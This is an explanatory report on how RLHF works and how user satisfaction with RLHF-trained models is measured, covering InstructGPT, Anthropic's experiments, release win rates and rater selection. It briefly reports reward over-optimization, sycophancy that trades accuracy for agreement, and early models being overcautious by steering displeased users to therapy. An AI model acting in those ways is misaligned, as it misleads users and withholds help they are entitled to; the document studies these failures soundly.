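# Measuring user satisfaction with RLHF-trained models on open-ended tasks

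## What RLHF is and what counts as a gain in user satisfaction

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers get high scores from the second model. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and most large developers of chat models have used it since. Because the training aims at what people like, its effects show up mainly in people's ratings, and most clearly on tasks that have no answer key, such as letters, advice, summaries and conversation. When developers report a gain in user satisfaction, they usually mean a rise in these ratings. How informative such a rise is depends on who gave the ratings and what they could see when they gave them.

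### How the training works

In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network processes a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting "base" model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the name George W. Bush and then continued with scraps of text about executive orders, internet gambling and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

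*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this gap an objective mismatch, because pretraining captures the statistics of language while the user wants a particular task done. For many tasks, a model can't be trained directly on the user's goal because nobody can write that goal down. The paper's example is a request for something funny, since there is no formula for humor.

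In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to produce similar ones. People wrote most of these examples in the early years, but other models now write most of them. After this step the model answers questions reliably, but the examples give only one answer per prompt, so they don't show which of two acceptable answers is better.

In RLHF, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to one prompt, and people pick the best or rank them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The method works largely because comparing answers is much easier than writing them; for example, many people who could not write a good sonnet can tell which of two is worse.

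The comparisons then train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training sets these numbers so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise votes into strength scores. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself and cannot be used to judge whether people would be content with the answer.

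In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, usually the fine-tuned one. The second term is a penalty for drift. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is a guess based on limited data, and it can give badly wrong scores to answers unlike those the labelers compared. An optimiser will find such answers if it is free to wander. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language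 and plain nonsense among the results.

The later stages of development now include both preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program replaces the reward model and checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known result or running code against tests. The Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts. For R1, released in early 2025, DeepSeek put a long RLVR run near the start and finished with a mixture of checkable problems and preference rewards. By 2026 several developers were training a separate specialist for each domain and then merging the specialists into one model. The order of the stages can matter. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Korean company Naver, reports a slight loss of reasoning ability when RLHF followed RLVR. In response,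 the team mixed both kinds of data in every batch and applied the drift penalty only to the RLHF part.

A user who prefers a 2026 model to its predecessor may be responding to sounder reasoning, a more agreeable manner, or both. To attribute the preference to RLHF specifically, an evaluator has to compare the same model before and after preference training.

### Open-ended tasks

An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no single correct one. One example is writing a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died. Thousands of different letters would be fine, a great many would be poor, and there is no reference letter to check them against. Calculating 17 × 24 is not open-ended, because only 408 is correct. Lambert makes the same contrast between a question about who is president, which has a right answer, and two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which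 can be judged by little more than which one a reader prefers.

Open-ended tasks were a large share of real use from early on. Ouyang and colleagues classified about 57% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent to early InstructGPT models as open-ended generation and brainstorming. Only about 18% were classification and question answering, the kinds of task that standard benchmarks covered best.

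Open-ended tasks can still have parts that are plainly right or wrong, though. A condolence letter that gets the dead man's name wrong contains an error, however graceful the rest of it is. Developers have started to make use of this by writing a rubric for each prompt, a list of criteria that a model uses to grade the answer. One rubric, for a request to propose artifacts for a museum exhibit, mixes hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture) with looser principles such as engaging language. Most open-ended tasks involve both kinds of criteria, and a single overall rating doesn't show how well the answer met each kind.

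### Preference, satisfaction, task success and later benefit

In an invented case, a landlord refuses to return a tenant's deposit, and the tenant asks a model how to bring a claim. The law allows thirty days to do so. One answer sympathises, sets out the tenant's argument and drafts a courteous letter to the landlord, but gives the deadline as sixty days. Another gives the right form and deadline in three curt lines.

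A hired labeler who sees both answers picks the warm one. This is a *preference*, a choice of one answer over another to the same prompt. The tenant sees only the warm answer and gives it three out of five, having hoped to learn the odds of winning. This is *satisfaction*, a rating of how well the answer served the person, without any comparison. A housing lawyer would fail the answer because a tenant who relied on it could file too late. The lawyer is judging *task success*, whether the job was done by some standard other than the rater's impression. The landlord then reads the courteous letter and pays within the week. The tenant is better off for having asked, despite the error, and this is the *later benefit*. If the landlord had refused to pay and the tenant had filed a claim on day forty-five, the tenant would have lost the deposit, but the earlier ratings would have been the same.

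The four results (a win, a middling score, a failure and a recovered deposit) come from different people at different times, and the easiest to collect come first. A labeler can state a preference in minutes, while judging task success requires someone who knows the law and measuring later benefit requires waiting weeks. RLHF trains on preferences, the easiest of the four to collect. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and sometimes every answer offered is wrong.

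The training signal can also diverge from users' judgments in other ways. The labelers of Ouyang and colleagues had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer meant, and the researchers acknowledged that they could guess wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues add that the people who judge the finished model may not be the ones whose choices trained the reward model. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) criticises the habit of treating a rising reward as proof of a better model. Reward models typically agreed with held-out human choices only 60 to 75% of the time, and nobody had shown that the reward tracks the results that matter after training. A higher reward therefore only predicts a gain, which people must confirm by rating the new model above the old one on the same tasks.

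### Reliability and validity

Evaluators cannot observe helpfulness directly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats it as a latent property, or construct, which the evaluator first defines and then measures with an instrument made of tasks and questions. Any such instrument is judged separately on its *reliability*, the degree to which repeated or independent ratings agree, and its *validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of what it is said to measure.

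Reliability is easier to report than validity. The labelers who produced Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where choosing at random between two answers would give 50%. If ten labelers compare the two tenancy answers and all choose the warm one, their agreement is perfect. The result is a valid measure of which answer reads more pleasantly, but it is worthless as a measure of which answer protects the tenant's claim, and ten more labelers with the same knowledge would not improve it. Validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, so the same ratings can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

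*Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out several ways to examine validity that apply fairly easily to satisfaction. Content validity is whether the tasks cover the important parts of what people use the model for. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts a later outcome, such as whether the tenant files on time. Criterion validity is whether the score correlates with an established measure of the same thing. Face validity, the weakest of these, is whether a test looks right at first sight, as a five-star rating does.

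Automated raters can give consistent scores without being accurate. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), language models scored people's symptoms. The scores were highly consistent across symptoms (median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum), but across raters, this consistency was almost uncorrelated with how well the scores identified people with depression (0.02). A model can form one general impression and score every symptom to match it, even if the impression is wrong. Raters whose scores stayed stable when the researchers reworded the question tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.71), though this check was better at exposing fragile set-ups than at finding one that beat a sensible default.

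Several capable raters can agree and still be wrong if they all answer the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that was meant to count the falsehoods models asserted, but counted any statement at odds with the truth, including a model's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable model judges reproduced the error under the same scoring. The error was more common on one side of the experiment, so it biased the comparison. Evaluations of RLHF are open to the same bias. If the training makes answers longer and warmer, and raters mistake length and warmth for quality, their error consistently favours the trained model, and a larger sample makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

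Training adds another difficulty, described by the popular form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." RLHF makes predicted preference a target by design. Lambert describes the usual course of over-optimization, in which the reward keeps climbing while real quality rises, levels off and then falls. The model may learn to give long, confident-sounding answers, or become sycophantic, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Anthropic researchers saw part of this in 2022 when they split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The test was mild because both reward models were trained on the same pool of judgments, so an error the labelers shared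 would have raised both scores.

### Who judges, and what they can see

Which of these errors a judge can catch depends on the setting of the rating. Anthropic's early labelers held a conversation with the model and chose between two replies. Arena, a public website, shows visitors two answers from unnamed models and lets them declare a tie. ChatGPT has sometimes shown ordinary users two answers; Lambert reproduces one such pair so similar in content that the user's choice provides little information. Many products offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a company can also treat behaviour as a rating, such as asking for a new answer or closing the tab.

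| Where | Who judges | What they see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired labelers | Contractors who follow written instructions | Two or more answers, often to a stranger's prompt | What the stranger meant, and what came of the advice |
| Public votes | Visitors to a website, usually with their own prompts | Two answers side by side, without the models' names | Errors outside their own knowledge, and later consequences |
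| Deployed products | Users in the course of their own work | Usually one answer, with their full purpose in mind | The better answer they might have had, and errors that have not yet caused trouble |
| Automated judges | A language model with a prompt or rubric | The text of the prompt and answers, plus any criteria | The user's situation and reaction, and anything the criteria leave out |

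## The first measured gains: hired labelers comparing outputs

The first solid evidence that RLHF produces answers people prefer came from three experiments, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, published between 2020 and 2022. In each, researchers trained a model with RLHF and paid people to compare its outputs with those of other models or human writers. The gains were large, but most of the people judging the answers had not needed them.

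### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI began with the narrow task of summarizing Reddit posts. Many Reddit users add a "TL;DR", a summary of a sentence or two, to a long post. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to write these summaries and compared them with the posters' own. They kept only posts whose TL;DRs were between 24 and 48 tokens long, so that length would vary little. A labeler read the post and picked the better of the two summaries, so a score of 50% would mean that labelers chose the model's summary as often as the poster's.

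A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of its size) won 61% of these comparisons after training on human feedback. A model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43%. Labelers also rated summaries on 7-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart's summaries and 23% for the posters' own. The model improved most in coverage, which measures how much of the important information a summary kept.

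In an earlier project, OpenAI's labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought average, and the models trained on those ratings had produced the same kind of summary. This time, OpenAI said, it hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, held video calls with them and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The people who wrote the posts did not rate the summaries. The 61% therefore measures quality as the researchers defined it, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who will read nothing else.

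The labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. Adjusting for length cut the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from RLHF itself. The RLHF training data took thousands of labeler hours, and the researchers did not spend a similar amount on well-written example summaries for supervised training. The supervised models learned from summaries Reddit users had written, and better examples might have closed part of the gap.

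The team also deliberately over-trained some models by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Labelers' ratings rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. One over-trained model summarized a post by a 28-year-old man who wondered if he was too old to take up gymnastics. Its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

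### InstructGPT

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to prompts that customers typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. About 40 contractors, most of whom had passed a screening test, wrote example answers, ranked outputs for training and carried out the main evaluation. The researchers divided the prompts by customer, so every test prompt came from a customer whose prompts were not used in training.

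Labelers first judged each output on its own, rating its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes/no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, broke a stated constraint, made up facts or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Then they ranked all the outputs for the prompt, with ties encouraged. The researchers computed each model's win rate against the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They chose this baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models compared.

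The largest InstructGPT model beat every version of GPT-3 of its own size:

| Opponent, all with 175 billion parameters | Share of comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on labelers' example answers | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of benchmark tasks | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79% ± 4 |

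A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the customer's request to show the model what kind of reply to give. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the one with the highest reward model score was used, so this baseline was reasonably strong.

The well-known 85% figure combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The 73.4% figure comes closest to the effect of RLHF alone, because the comparison model started from the same base model and was trained on the same example answers. Labelers also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

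The researchers checked whether the model had learned only the preferences of the 40 labelers who helped train it. They hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of its work in training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. In another check, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers outside their training set, against 72.4% for labelers in it. The preference for InstructGPT therefore extended beyond the original group, at least to other contractors doing the same job.

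The yes/no questions showed where some of the gain came from. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also attempted the right task more often and followed limits such as "two paragraphs or less" more reliably. Violent content and other serious faults were too rare to show a difference between the models.

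On public benchmarks, RLHF did damage. The researchers repaired much of it by mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to this repaired version. The scores below are for 175-billion-parameter models given no worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
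|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

On DROP, most of the decline had already appeared in the supervised model, so RLHF was not the only cause. The two versions in the last two columns differ by 16 points on SQuADv2 and 10 on translation, yet labelers liked them about equally. A team that looked only at preference would have had little reason to choose the repaired version.

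### Why the gain appeared on customers' prompts

The customers' prompts were mostly open-ended, with few of the classification and question-answering tasks that fill public benchmarks. FLAN and T0 are collections that pair such benchmark tasks with written instructions. Models trained on them learned to follow instructions, but did worse on the customers' prompts than the model fine-tuned on labelers' examples. Ouyang and colleagues say this is because the collections contain too little variety and favor tasks that are easy to score automatically.

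Plain GPT-3 also failed obviously at open-ended requests. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the failure, but it is consistent with the labelers' yes/no answers across the test set. A labeler needs no expertise to prefer a story to a list of writing assignments, and part of the 85% must come from comparisons as one-sided as this. Because later models and their rivals all attempt the task, a developer can achieve that part of the gain only once.

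### How far the InstructGPT result reaches

The labelers had to guess what strangers wanted. For borderline cases, their instructions told them to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Their answers were a sensible but indirect measure of the customer's opinion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were also training the model on their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and settled the hard cases in a shared chat room.

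The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, but from different customers. These customers had been using early InstructGPT models and wrote their requests as instructions, which put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage. To check whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse, so phrasing does not explain the gain. The narrow customer base is a more serious limitation. For most of the project, customers came off a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The result is therefore good evidence about what similar customers would get, but weaker evidence about other users.

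Labelers put helpfulness first when grading outputs for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The exception was when one output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. The change probably made the test harder for InstructGPT, which had been trained on different priorities, so its win is more convincing. But it also makes the result a poorer measure of satisfaction, because a customer may be satisfied with a helpful answer that contains a false claim, while a labeler following these rules would usually mark it down.

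Sometimes both answers were bad. One prompt was a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3's answer was a ramble about tasting enlightenment, and InstructGPT's was that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The 1–7 ratings partly address this problem because a labeler can give both answers a low score.

### Anthropic's conversations

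In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published a few weeks after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers converse with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn, workers saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The people judging helpfulness were closer to real users because they had written the requests themselves and knew what they meant, although they were still making up tasks for pay.

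The researchers gave much looser instructions than OpenAI had. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant and selected them for the quality of their writing, not for agreement with the researchers. Agreement between workers and researchers was correspondingly low.

In one comparison, professional writers composed model conversations, and crowdworkers compared the writers' final replies with those of an RLHF model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The crowdworkers preferred the model's replies about 56 or 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and few resembled requests that would have much practical value. A second model, trained for helpfulness alone, won only 51% of its comparisons with the same writers, even though crowdworkers had found it more helpful than the first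 model in ordinary conversations. The models' order probably reversed because the writers' prompts were unlike the crowdworkers' own.

The workers did little fact-checking. Although the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful, they often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught with one click. Human feedback stops penalizing errors once they are too subtle for workers to notice. For example, the model's account of the origin of the word "gaol" contained mistakes that the researchers thought most readers could not spot without a reference book.

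Pleasing people also conflicted with avoiding harm. Some early models were too cautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained only to be helpful over models trained to be both helpful and harmless.

Anthropic's benchmark results differed from OpenAI's. Small models got worse after RLHF, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly every test when the prompt contained no worked examples, and held steady when it did. On HellaSwag, which both studies used, RLHF lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model until the researchers added pretraining text, whereas Anthropic's large models gained without that step. The two teams' methods differed in several ways, so the contrast does not identify a cause, but it shows that large models need not lose ability when they learn to please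 raters.

### The charge that RLHF changes only style

Critics have long said that RLHF is "just style transfer", meaning that it changes how a model presents information without adding substance. Lambert gives an example that seems to support them. Before preference training, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 70B explained RLHF in four plain paragraphs. Afterwards, it gave roughly the same information at greater length, with bold labels and numbered lists. The training used a length-controlled version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

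Lambert replies that style is part of what people value. Readers buy new books that retell familiar stories, and users benefit from a model that is more enjoyable to use. The style people like isn't always wordy. Lambert thinks Llama 3's chat models were popular because they were more succinct and clever than their rivals. He also argues that RLHF done well raises scores on other evaluations.

But he concedes a good deal to the critics. Around 2023 and 2024, many teams tuned small models until they appeared to beat GPT-4 on automated chat tests, but few people used those models. Alibaba's developers wrote that DPO improved an early Qwen model's human preference results but worsened its benchmark results. Some later teams have chosen differently. Olmo 3's developers passed over versions with higher chat scores and released one that was stronger in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

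The first experiments are evidence that the gains weren't only a matter of length and style. Length explained only a third of the gap in the summary study, and InstructGPT made up facts half as often as plain GPT-3, though that comparison includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Human graders found only a small improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An automatic grader rated 69% of the largest InstructGPT's answers true and informative, against 25% for GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overstated the gain.

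A more careful version of the criticism is that RLHF teaches a model little and mainly changes which of its possible answers it gives. Bai and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the model's divergence from its starting point:

$$\Delta r \propto \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

This is expected for small adjustments. If the model's probabilities shift by a small amount $\delta$, the reward rises in proportion to $\delta$ and the divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$, so the reward gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. The researchers saw a similar curve in the summary study's results for a much simpler method, in which the unchanged model writes many answers and the reward model picks the best. They offer the connection as a conjecture.

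Even if the conjecture is right, RLHF improves more than style. A base model can produce an accurate summary or an invented one, and a story or a list of writing assignments, so users benefit when RLHF makes the better output more likely. However, Bai and colleagues raise the concern that their methods may align models only "on the surface" and leave harmful tendencies to appear in subtler situations. Preference ratings could not settle this, because raters see only the outputs they are asked to compare.

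### Preference results in release documents

Developers still publish win rates when they release models, usually with much less detail. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* reported that testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* describes these as win rates for different classes of query. OpenAI's post does not give the number of testers, their instructions or a margin of error. If there were only 100 comparisons, the margin on 56.8% would be about ten points either way, and the lead could be due to chance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if there were several thousand. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, reports that internal testers found it "warm, intuitive, and natural".

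xAI used a different design for Grok 4.1. From 1 to 14 November 2025, the company quietly gave early versions of the model to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons on live traffic. The new model won 64.78% of the time against the one it replaced.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-4.5 (2025) | Grok 4.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | About 40 contractors, plus a second group as a check | "Human testers" | People using the product |
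| Prompts | Real prompts from customers not used in training | Three classes of query | Live traffic |
| Opponent | Plain, prompted and fine-tuned GPT-3 | GPT-4o | The previous production model |
| Result | 85%, 71% and 73.4% | 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% | 64.78% |

xAI's design solves the oldest problem with the InstructGPT result, because the people choosing had asked the questions. It gives up the yes/no checks for invented facts and broken instructions, so a user's choice does not show whether the winning answer was more accurate or only more pleasant. The several "preliminary" versions in the trial also mean that the 64.78% may not describe exactly the model that xAI released.

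The smaller margins of 2025 do not mean that preference training has become less effective, since InstructGPT's weakest opponent often failed to attempt the task, while GPT-4o was a polished product of RLHF. The newer figures also reflect changes other than RLHF. GPT-4.5 had far more pretraining than its predecessor, and xAI used reasoning models in place of a human-trained reward model for part of Grok 4.1's training. Neither result compares a model with preference training to the same model without it, as the 73.4% above does.

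Recent announcements have also shifted toward professional work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, testers preferred GPT-5 to o3 70% of the time in a comparison of front-end code for web apps. In 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-5.4 as its best model for professional work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was also pleasant to talk to in a post quoted in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the July 2026 launch of Grok 4.5 as promoting a tool for coding and agentic work more than a consumer chatbot.

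*GDPval* is a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People who work in each occupation write the tasks, and experts choose the better output and explain their choice in writing. An accountant judging a spreadsheet can catch errors that a labeler without accounting training might miss, and readers can use the written explanations to check whether the winner was more correct or only better presented.

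## Choosing the tasks and the people who judge them

A win rate is an average over particular prompts and raters, so changing either can change which model wins.

### Where the prompts come from

Prompts collected from real use show what people ask of one product or website, and people may ask for very different things elsewhere. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 comparisons from Arena by topic and found that about 30% concerned programming and AI. On compar:IA, a similar voting site run by the French government, science and education made up almost a third. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, suggest that heavy use in schools may be the reason. Prompts from real use can also leave out confidential work. Visitors to compar:IA are often reluctant to enter it because any prompt they type may become public.

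Evaluators can avoid the privacy problem by paying people to make up requests. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a rating project from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. In it, 23,404 paid participants talked to models about whatever they liked. Information seeking accounted for 71.5% of the conversations, personal advice for 10.5% and technical assistance for only 2.4%. The two studies classified prompts differently, but a model strong at code would clearly gain less from HUMAINE's mix than from Arena's. People who invent a request for pay also have little at stake in the answer.

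Experts can supply tasks that seldom appear on public sites. For *GDPval*, OpenAI had professionals write tasks based on their own work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of their projects from freelancers who had already completed them. Each project came with a brief, the input files and the finished work. These tasks are realistic, but only some kinds of work fit the format. *GDPval* leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software or on talking to other people. *Remote Labor Index* excludes work that requires direct contact with a client or a long wait for results, such as improving a site's search ranking (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*).

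### From raw prompts to a test set

Arena's data include more than 1,000 bare greetings such as "hi there". The two answers to a greeting often differ very little, yet visitors picked a winner 79% of the time, which adds noise to the ranking. A question about how many r's there are in "strawberry" appears 205 times with slightly different wording. Exact matching misses such variants, so an evaluator also needs to compare prompts by meaning and keep one from each group of near-duplicates. Ouyang and colleagues used a simpler rule for InstructGPT, dropping prompts that shared a long opening with another. They also took at most 200 prompts from any one customer. Repetition can also reflect real demand. If thousands of tenants ask how to recover a deposit, the evaluator can keep one version of the question and give it more weight.

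One person's prompts tend to share subjects, phrasing and pasted background text. If some of them go into the training set and others into the test set, the model may do well on the test because it has seen similar material. Evaluators should put all of a person's prompts in the same set, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

A category quota sets how many prompts of each kind enter the test, so that rare but important kinds have enough to measure. The evaluator then has to decide how much each category counts in the total:

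$$W = \sum_c w_c\, p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is a model's win rate in category $c$ and $w_c$ is that category's share of the total. An invented example compares models A and B on coding, writing and advice, using two mixes that differ only in the share of each category.

| Category | A's win rate against B | Share in coding-heavy mix | Share in advice-heavy mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 62% | 60% | 20% |
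| Writing | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Advice | 41% | 20% | 60% |
| **A's overall win rate** | | **55.4%** | **47.0%** |

With the same votes, A wins under the first mix and loses under the second. If writing stays at 20%, A leads whenever coding makes up more than about 34% of the total. Similar shifts occur in Arena's data, where none of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20 but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. An evaluator should therefore base the weights on the intended use and publish the category results, so that readers with other uses can apply their own weights.

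Both answers to an easy prompt are usually good, so evaluators often filter for difficulty to save raters' time. If the filter depends on the failures of one model in the comparison, it can make that model lose. Suppose models A and B each fail 20% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the evaluator keeps only the prompts that A failed and scores the same answers, A fails all of them and B fails 20%. It is safer to have people rate difficulty from the prompt alone, as GDPval's reviewers did, or to use the failures of several models that are not in the comparison. Those models should come from different developers, since models from the same family may share weaknesses. Evaluators also have to finalize the filter before anyone rates the answers.

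### Single answers and whole conversations

Single answers are easy to compare, and any difference in the ratings comes from the text on the screen. But rating them doesn't test whether a model asks a useful question, remembers what the user said earlier or recovers from a mistake. It can also make models look better than they would in real use, because the prompts may supply context that a real user would leave out. GDPval's prompts normally contain everything needed for the job. When OpenAI cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

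HUMAINE required at least three turns, and the median conversation had six. Participants typed each message once, and both models received it. Petrova and colleagues chose this design because separate conversations would soon diverge. If one model gave a short fact and the other a long tutorial, the participant would ask them different things next. But when one model asks a clarifying question and the other doesn't, sending both the same reply will suit only one of the conversations.

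A conversation of six turns is still too short to show whether a model's manner changes or its answers get worse over a long exchange. Longer conversations take more of each rater's time, and a single rating at the end doesn't show which turn led to it. Some evaluators have a second model play the user, which makes long conversations easy to produce but leaves out a real person's reaction.

### Who gives the judgment

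The person who wrote a prompt knows what it was for and can tell when an answer misses the point, but is often less able to tell whether the answer is true, which may be why they asked. Jung and colleagues tested this on 2,143 Arena comparisons with definite mathematical answers, using two language models to check which answers were right. In 23% of the comparisons, one answer was right and the other wrong, and Arena visitors chose the right one only 74% of the time. Their mistakes tended to involve complex formulas and precise calculations such as discounts and taxes. In another 67% of the comparisons, both answers were right, but visitors still named a winner in 56% of those cases, so they must have been judging something other than correctness. The winning answers often stood out for being brief, detailed or clearly laid out.

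A trained third-party rater can apply one standard to every answer and check each against the stated limits. With enough time, the rater can also look up facts that a casual visitor would accept without checking. But the rater has to guess the purpose of a stranger's request, as InstructGPT's labelers did, and instructions can't give the rater expertise in a subject such as tax law.

A domain expert can find errors that neither of the others would notice. But the expert doesn't know the asker's circumstances either, and may favor an answer that colleagues would admire over one that a beginner could use. Experts also disagree with one another. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labelers did. The tasks were different, so expertise may still improve agreement, but hiring experts clearly doesn't remove the need for several opinions.

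### Screening and pay

GDPval's experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation (the average was 14) and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Grading one comparison took them more than an hour on average, so this approach is affordable only for a few hundred tasks. HUMAINE needed many more people and checked their effort instead of their knowledge. Participants earned £9 an hour, and a language model flagged one-word messages and repeated text. Less than 1.6% of the sample received three warnings and had to leave. Participants could pass these checks and still prefer a wrong answer.

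Compar:IA doesn't pay its visitors or require an account, so they have no financial reason to rush through votes, but the operators can't screen them or find out how carefully they read. The form of payment matters as well as the amount, because a fee per comparison, unlike an hourly rate, rewards speed. None of these projects varied pay while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from them how much pay affects quality.

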